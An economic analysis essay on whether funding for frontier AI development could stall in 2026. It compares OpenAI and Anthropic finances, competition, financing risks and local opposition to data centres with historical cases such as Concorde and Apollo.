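Anthropic first published detailed finances in October 2026, when it applied to sell shares on the stock market. Its revenue for the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, about 13.5 times as much as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). Its net loss was $80.7 billion, one of the largest any company has recorded in half a year, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge for the increased value of notes that investors can convert into shares. Its operating loss was $693 million, and its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used.

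The table gives third-quarter figures. The revenue and growth come from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), and the losses from *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026).

| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | about $17 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | nearly 50 percent | about 47 percent |
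| Operating loss, including pay in shares | about $13.5 billion | $567 million |
| Loss per dollar of revenue | $1.35 | 3 cents |

Some reports give OpenAI's loss as $10.9 billion because they leave out $2.6 billion of pay in shares, as the Chinese financial site 金融界 explains in *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). The two revenue figures are also not fully comparable, because Anthropic counts everything its cloud partners sell on its behalf, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). This makes Anthropic's revenue look larger but should hardly affect its losses, since Anthropic also deducts the partners' share as an expense.

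OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, about 80 percent more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027. These figures first appeared in The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). The 2027 forecast assumes that revenue triples, from about $35 billion to $105 billion. If revenue only doubled and OpenAI still spent as planned, it would need roughly $75 billion from investors and lenders instead of $40 billion.

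Apollo earned no revenue, and the Super Collider cost about $2 billion without producing any physics results. AI companies can pay for part of the next model with revenue from the current one, which makes a halt less likely. The closest historical case is chipmaking, where companies used growing sales to pay for more research.

But quarterly sales figures can also disappoint investors. In October OpenAI put its annualised revenue (what it would earn in a year at the current rate) at about $50 billion. That was $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026).

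Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter, with a margin of 19 percent, excluding pay in shares and some donations. British Airways also made an operating profit on Concorde, but only because taxpayers had already paid to develop the aircraft. Anthropic's profit means more, because companies normally count research as an expense in the year they do it. But Anthropic went back to an operating loss in the third quarter as its costs jumped, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), and the company has warned investors to expect more losses.

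### One model for many markets

A developer can recover the huge fixed cost of a frontier model only from a very large market, as Martens pointed out. OpenAI has such a market, with more than 100 million paying users, according to 金融界. Spread over that many people, a training budget of $10 billion a year comes to $100 each, or about $8 a month, and business customers pay part of it. Britain and France could spread the cost of developing Concorde over only 14 airliners.

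The same model can write software, translate contracts and help with homework. Developers also make smaller, cheaper models from a large one and let other companies build products on it, which brings in customers who would never pay for the original. A halt is less likely with such a broad range of customers, because a fall in demand from one industry should hurt an AI company less than the loss of New York passengers would have hurt Concorde.

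The range of customers paying for AI is easy to exaggerate, though. Five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and much of its success with companies comes from its tools for programmers. OpenAI began showing advertisements in its chatbot in February, and by August they were earning money at an annual rate of $1 billion, only about 2 percent of its annualised revenue.

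Customers may also take a long time to benefit. Martens cites research by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found that firms adopting new software first have to spend heavily on changing how they work, so their measured productivity falls before it rises. If AI follows the same pattern, some customers may cut back on it while their productivity is down and never get the later gains.

### When a model is good enough

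In July 2026, after reading a talk by the programmer Maciej Cegłowski, Raffel asked whether language models would level off as airliners did. In the 1960s many people expected aircraft to keep getting faster, and Boeing treated the 747 as secondary to its supersonic airliner. Sixty years later airliners still look much like the 747, because too few passengers would pay to cross the Atlantic in half the time.

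Raffel doubts that someone who wants a taco recipe needs a model that can solve open problems in mathematics. He cites reports that some small models can run on modest home computers and, with suitable tools, are nearly as useful for programming as the best models of late 2025. He suggests that developers might do better to shrink models that are already good enough than to build larger ones.

So far customers have kept buying the newer models. In the quarter that began as Raffel was writing, OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly half. The Straits Times attributes the growth to strong demand for the company's latest software. But OpenAI had also cut its prices, so the growth doesn't show how much more people would pay for a better model.

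Each doubling of an aircraft's speed saves passengers less time than the last. The first doubling takes three and a half hours off a seven-hour flight, and the second takes off only another hour and three-quarters. But an AI model that can finish a two-day task does something that a model limited to one-day tasks can't do at all, and its customers may gain more from each doubling of task length than from the one before.

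Whether a company should pay for a better model depends on how much of its revenue comes from customers who would pay more for one. Suppose it has sales of $40 billion a year, and a better model would cost an extra $6 billion and last a year. The customers who want it would pay 50 percent more than they do now. If they account for a fifth of sales, the company would take in an extra $4 billion, which is less than the model costs, so it should refuse. If they account for half, it would take in an extra $10 billion and should go ahead, even if most of its users are happy with the old model.

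Satisfied users make a halt more likely, as the passengers who chose the 747 did. Concorde had a minority of customers who would pay for something better, but too few to justify a successor. AI companies currently have a much larger minority of such customers, mostly businesses.

### How imitation reduces the captured return

Users can gain a great deal from a model whose developer earns very little. The developer can charge well above its running costs only while nobody else offers a model as good. Rivals catch up by hiring the developer's researchers, reading published work and sometimes training their own models on the model's answers. Some then release an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run. Many companies can sell access to that model, so competition pushes its price down towards the cost of running it.

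Suppose a model costs $3 billion to develop and is out of date after a year. It is worth $1 billion a month to its users, beyond the cost of running it. The developer keeps $500 million of that each month while no other model matches it, and $100 million once an open-weight model does.

| Months before a rival matches it | Developer's captured return ($ billion) | Users' gain ($ billion) | Developer's profit or loss ($ billion) |
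|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4.8 | 7.2 | +1.8 |
| 6 | 3.6 | 8.4 | +0.6 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 9.6 | −0.6 |

The developer breaks even if its lead lasts four and a half months. If it expects a lead of only three months, it should not build the model, even though the step would cost $3 billion and users would gain $9.6 billion from it. Epoch AI estimates that open models trail by six or seven months in cybersecurity, and a lead of that length would leave the developer a small profit in this example.

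The closest historical case is the 450 mm wafer, which equipment makers declined to develop because chipmakers would have received most of the savings.

Competition already seems to be reducing the share of AI's benefit that the leading developers keep. OpenAI's price cuts helped it recover ground it had lost to Anthropic. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from more than 140 percent to about 47 percent, though the earlier pace could hardly have lasted. Distributors also take a share, and nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it for customers. The developers' share is hard to measure because outsiders can see what users pay but not what the models are worth to them.

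### Several payers, with some of the same backers

According to *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026), the Bank counts six companies as *hyperscalers*, the largest cloud companies: Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX. OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies also develop frontier or near-frontier models. If one of these companies refused to pay for a larger model, its customers could move to the others, as AMD moved to TSMC. The whole field is therefore much less likely to stop than any one company.

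Rivalry can also lead companies to take steps that a monopolist would refuse. Suppose a $4 billion model would add only $2 billion to the industry's profits but would move another $5 billion to whichever company had it. A monopolist would lose $2 billion by building the model, since it already has all the customers. One of several rivals would gain $3 billion, and the others might then have to build their own to win the business back. Martens observed in 2024 that companies justified their spending by saying they could not risk missing the opportunity, and that stock markets seemed to reward the spending.

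AI companies also have somewhat different reasons for paying, so they may not all stop at once. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its shareholders' financial interests against the long-term benefit of humanity. Its seven founders together have 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. Its managers could therefore stop developing models while they were still profitable, or continue when other shareholders thought them unprofitable, although they could not make anyone buy new shares.

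AI development has many funders, but they are not fully independent of one another. Amazon runs data centres for Anthropic, sells access to Anthropic's models and competes with it. Some investors own shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic, including one who told the Financial Times that the two companies did not deserve such similar valuations. An investor who lost faith in AI as a whole could stop financing both companies.

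Governments might step in if private payers withdrew. They may want AI for defence, for prestige or to avoid depending on foreign suppliers, much as the American government wanted a Moon landing and Japan wants its own chip factories. The American government could easily afford one company's training budget, but replacing all the private investment would be much harder, because that investment is several times larger as a share of GDP than Apollo spending was at its peak. Rising public debt has also left governments less able to respond to shocks, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026). A government's interest can also fade once a race seems to be won, as the American government's did after 1969. On balance, state motives make a halt less likely, though governments and developers sometimes clash, as in Anthropic's legal fight with the US Department of War.

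### How many payers could withdraw together

The hyperscalers at first paid for most of their data centres with profits from their other businesses, but they now rely more on outside funding. The Bank of England's *All chips in!* cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that AI infrastructure would cost $2.9 trillion between 2025 and 2028, with $1.5 trillion coming from outside funding. About $800 billion of that would be private credit, which is lending by investment funds instead of banks.

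In November 2026 the Bank of England expected the hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of bonds that year, over twice as much as in 2025, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8 percent of the bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings, and roughly two-fifths of what the five largest technology companies were expected to invest in 2026. With chipmakers and data-centre operators included, the industry was borrowing more than the British government. The Bank expected the industry to need to borrow even more in 2027.

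Bonds are only part of what these companies owe or have promised to pay. The Bank of England put the hyperscalers' potential exposure at just over $4 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). The total includes existing debt, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities, and is not a forecast of losses.

The Bank described the financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". In a simple example of circular financing, a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which pays the money to a cloud company for compute. The cloud company then spends it on chips from the chipmaker. The cloud company and the chipmaker can each report $10 billion of sales, although nobody outside the three companies has bought anything. If the chipmaker stops investing, the developer can't pay for its compute, the cloud company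 cancels its order and the chipmaker loses the sale.

Long contracts connect companies in a similar way. Anthropic faces a compute bill of $895 billion, according to Euronews' *Anthropic swings to loss as massive compute bill looms over IPO* (2026). That equals about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year. Anthropic can pay only if it keeps growing quickly. If it could not pay, its suppliers would lose income that they may already have borrowed against.

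Payers could also withdraw while users were still satisfied with the models. Investors judge all AI companies on much the same evidence, so bad news about one can lower their expectations for the rest. Lenders then charge more, and new shares sell for less. Suppose a company borrows $40 billion for a data centre that should earn $2.8 billion a year after other costs. With the same chips and customers, the project makes money at an interest rate of 5 percent, when interest is $2 billion a year, but loses money at 8 percent, when it is $3.2 billion.

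The airlines that dropped Concorde one after another in 1973 had also faced the same costs as each other. Finance makes a halt in AI more likely and could make it sudden. But if companies stopped only because they couldn't raise money, they could start again as soon as lenders came back.

By early December 2026, investors were nervous but had not withdrawn in large numbers. *‘Not everybody always wins’* (Dina, 2026) reports that Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, warned in the autumn of possible market shocks from AI. Share prices had since fallen sharply but were still high by some measures, according to 信報財經新聞's *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026). Yet the Bank found that stress had not spread far between markets.

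Anthropic raised more than $100 billion, a record, when it went public in November. Meanwhile, OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round and had extended the deadline. Lenders also charge it a lot because none of the big rating agencies has assessed its credit. Dina reports that OpenAI may have to accept a lower valuation when it goes public. Investors were evidently choosing between AI companies rather than abandoning them all. If OpenAI had to cut back, the field would probably carry on without it, as chipmaking did when GlobalFoundries stopped.

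The hyperscalers could also continue at a slower pace without outside money. Morgan Stanley estimated that they would pay for nearly half of the infrastructure themselves. But they might not want to continue if the lenders had left because the profits looked too small.

### What a withdrawal would leave behind

If the funding stopped, the chips and data centres would still work. The chips could keep running AI models to answer customers' questions at their original speed. At the depreciation rate Cottier and colleagues assumed, a chip keeps about 52 percent of its value after two years and 37 percent after three.

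In a collapse, prices would fall faster than that, which would help whoever still had money. Suppose a lender takes over a data centre that cost $40 billion and sells it for $12 billion. The new owner needs a return on only $12 billion, so it can rent out compute much more cheaply than the builder could. British Airways had the same advantage with Concorde. A developer that rented the cheap compute might afford a training run that had been too expensive before the collapse. In December 2026, The Information reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates, which were small signs of a compute surplus.

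AI work would also be easier to resume than Apollo would have been. AI researchers who lost their jobs could find similar work more easily than Apollo's engineers did, because so many companies use AI. A trained model is a file that its owner can store and copy exactly, so a company could start again from its last model, whereas NASA could not build another Saturn V from the drawings alone.

The supply of new chips would survive a halt least well. If orders fell for several years, chipmakers might postpone their next nodes, and a company that wanted to restart would have to use older chips. Whatever survived could therefore shorten a halt, but it would not prevent one.

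### Opposition to data centres

People who live near a data centre put up with problems such as noise and pressure on the electricity supply, whether or not they use AI. In November 2026 Futurism said American voters had delivered an "overwhelming rebuke" to data centres, and OpenAI began a campaign to change their minds, according to The Straits Times. The closest historical case is the sonic boom, which disturbed people who gained nothing from the flight and led the American government to ban supersonic flight over land. Opposition to data centres also makes a halt more likely, but companies have more ways round it. An airliner could not fly from New York to Los Angeles without crossing land, but a company refused permission in one county can build in another and serve the same customers by cable. For now, opposition mostly adds delay and expense. If a dispute kept $25 billion of chips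 idle for six months, they would lose nearly $4 billion in value at the rate given above. A legal halt would require a national ban, or refusals in a great many places at once.
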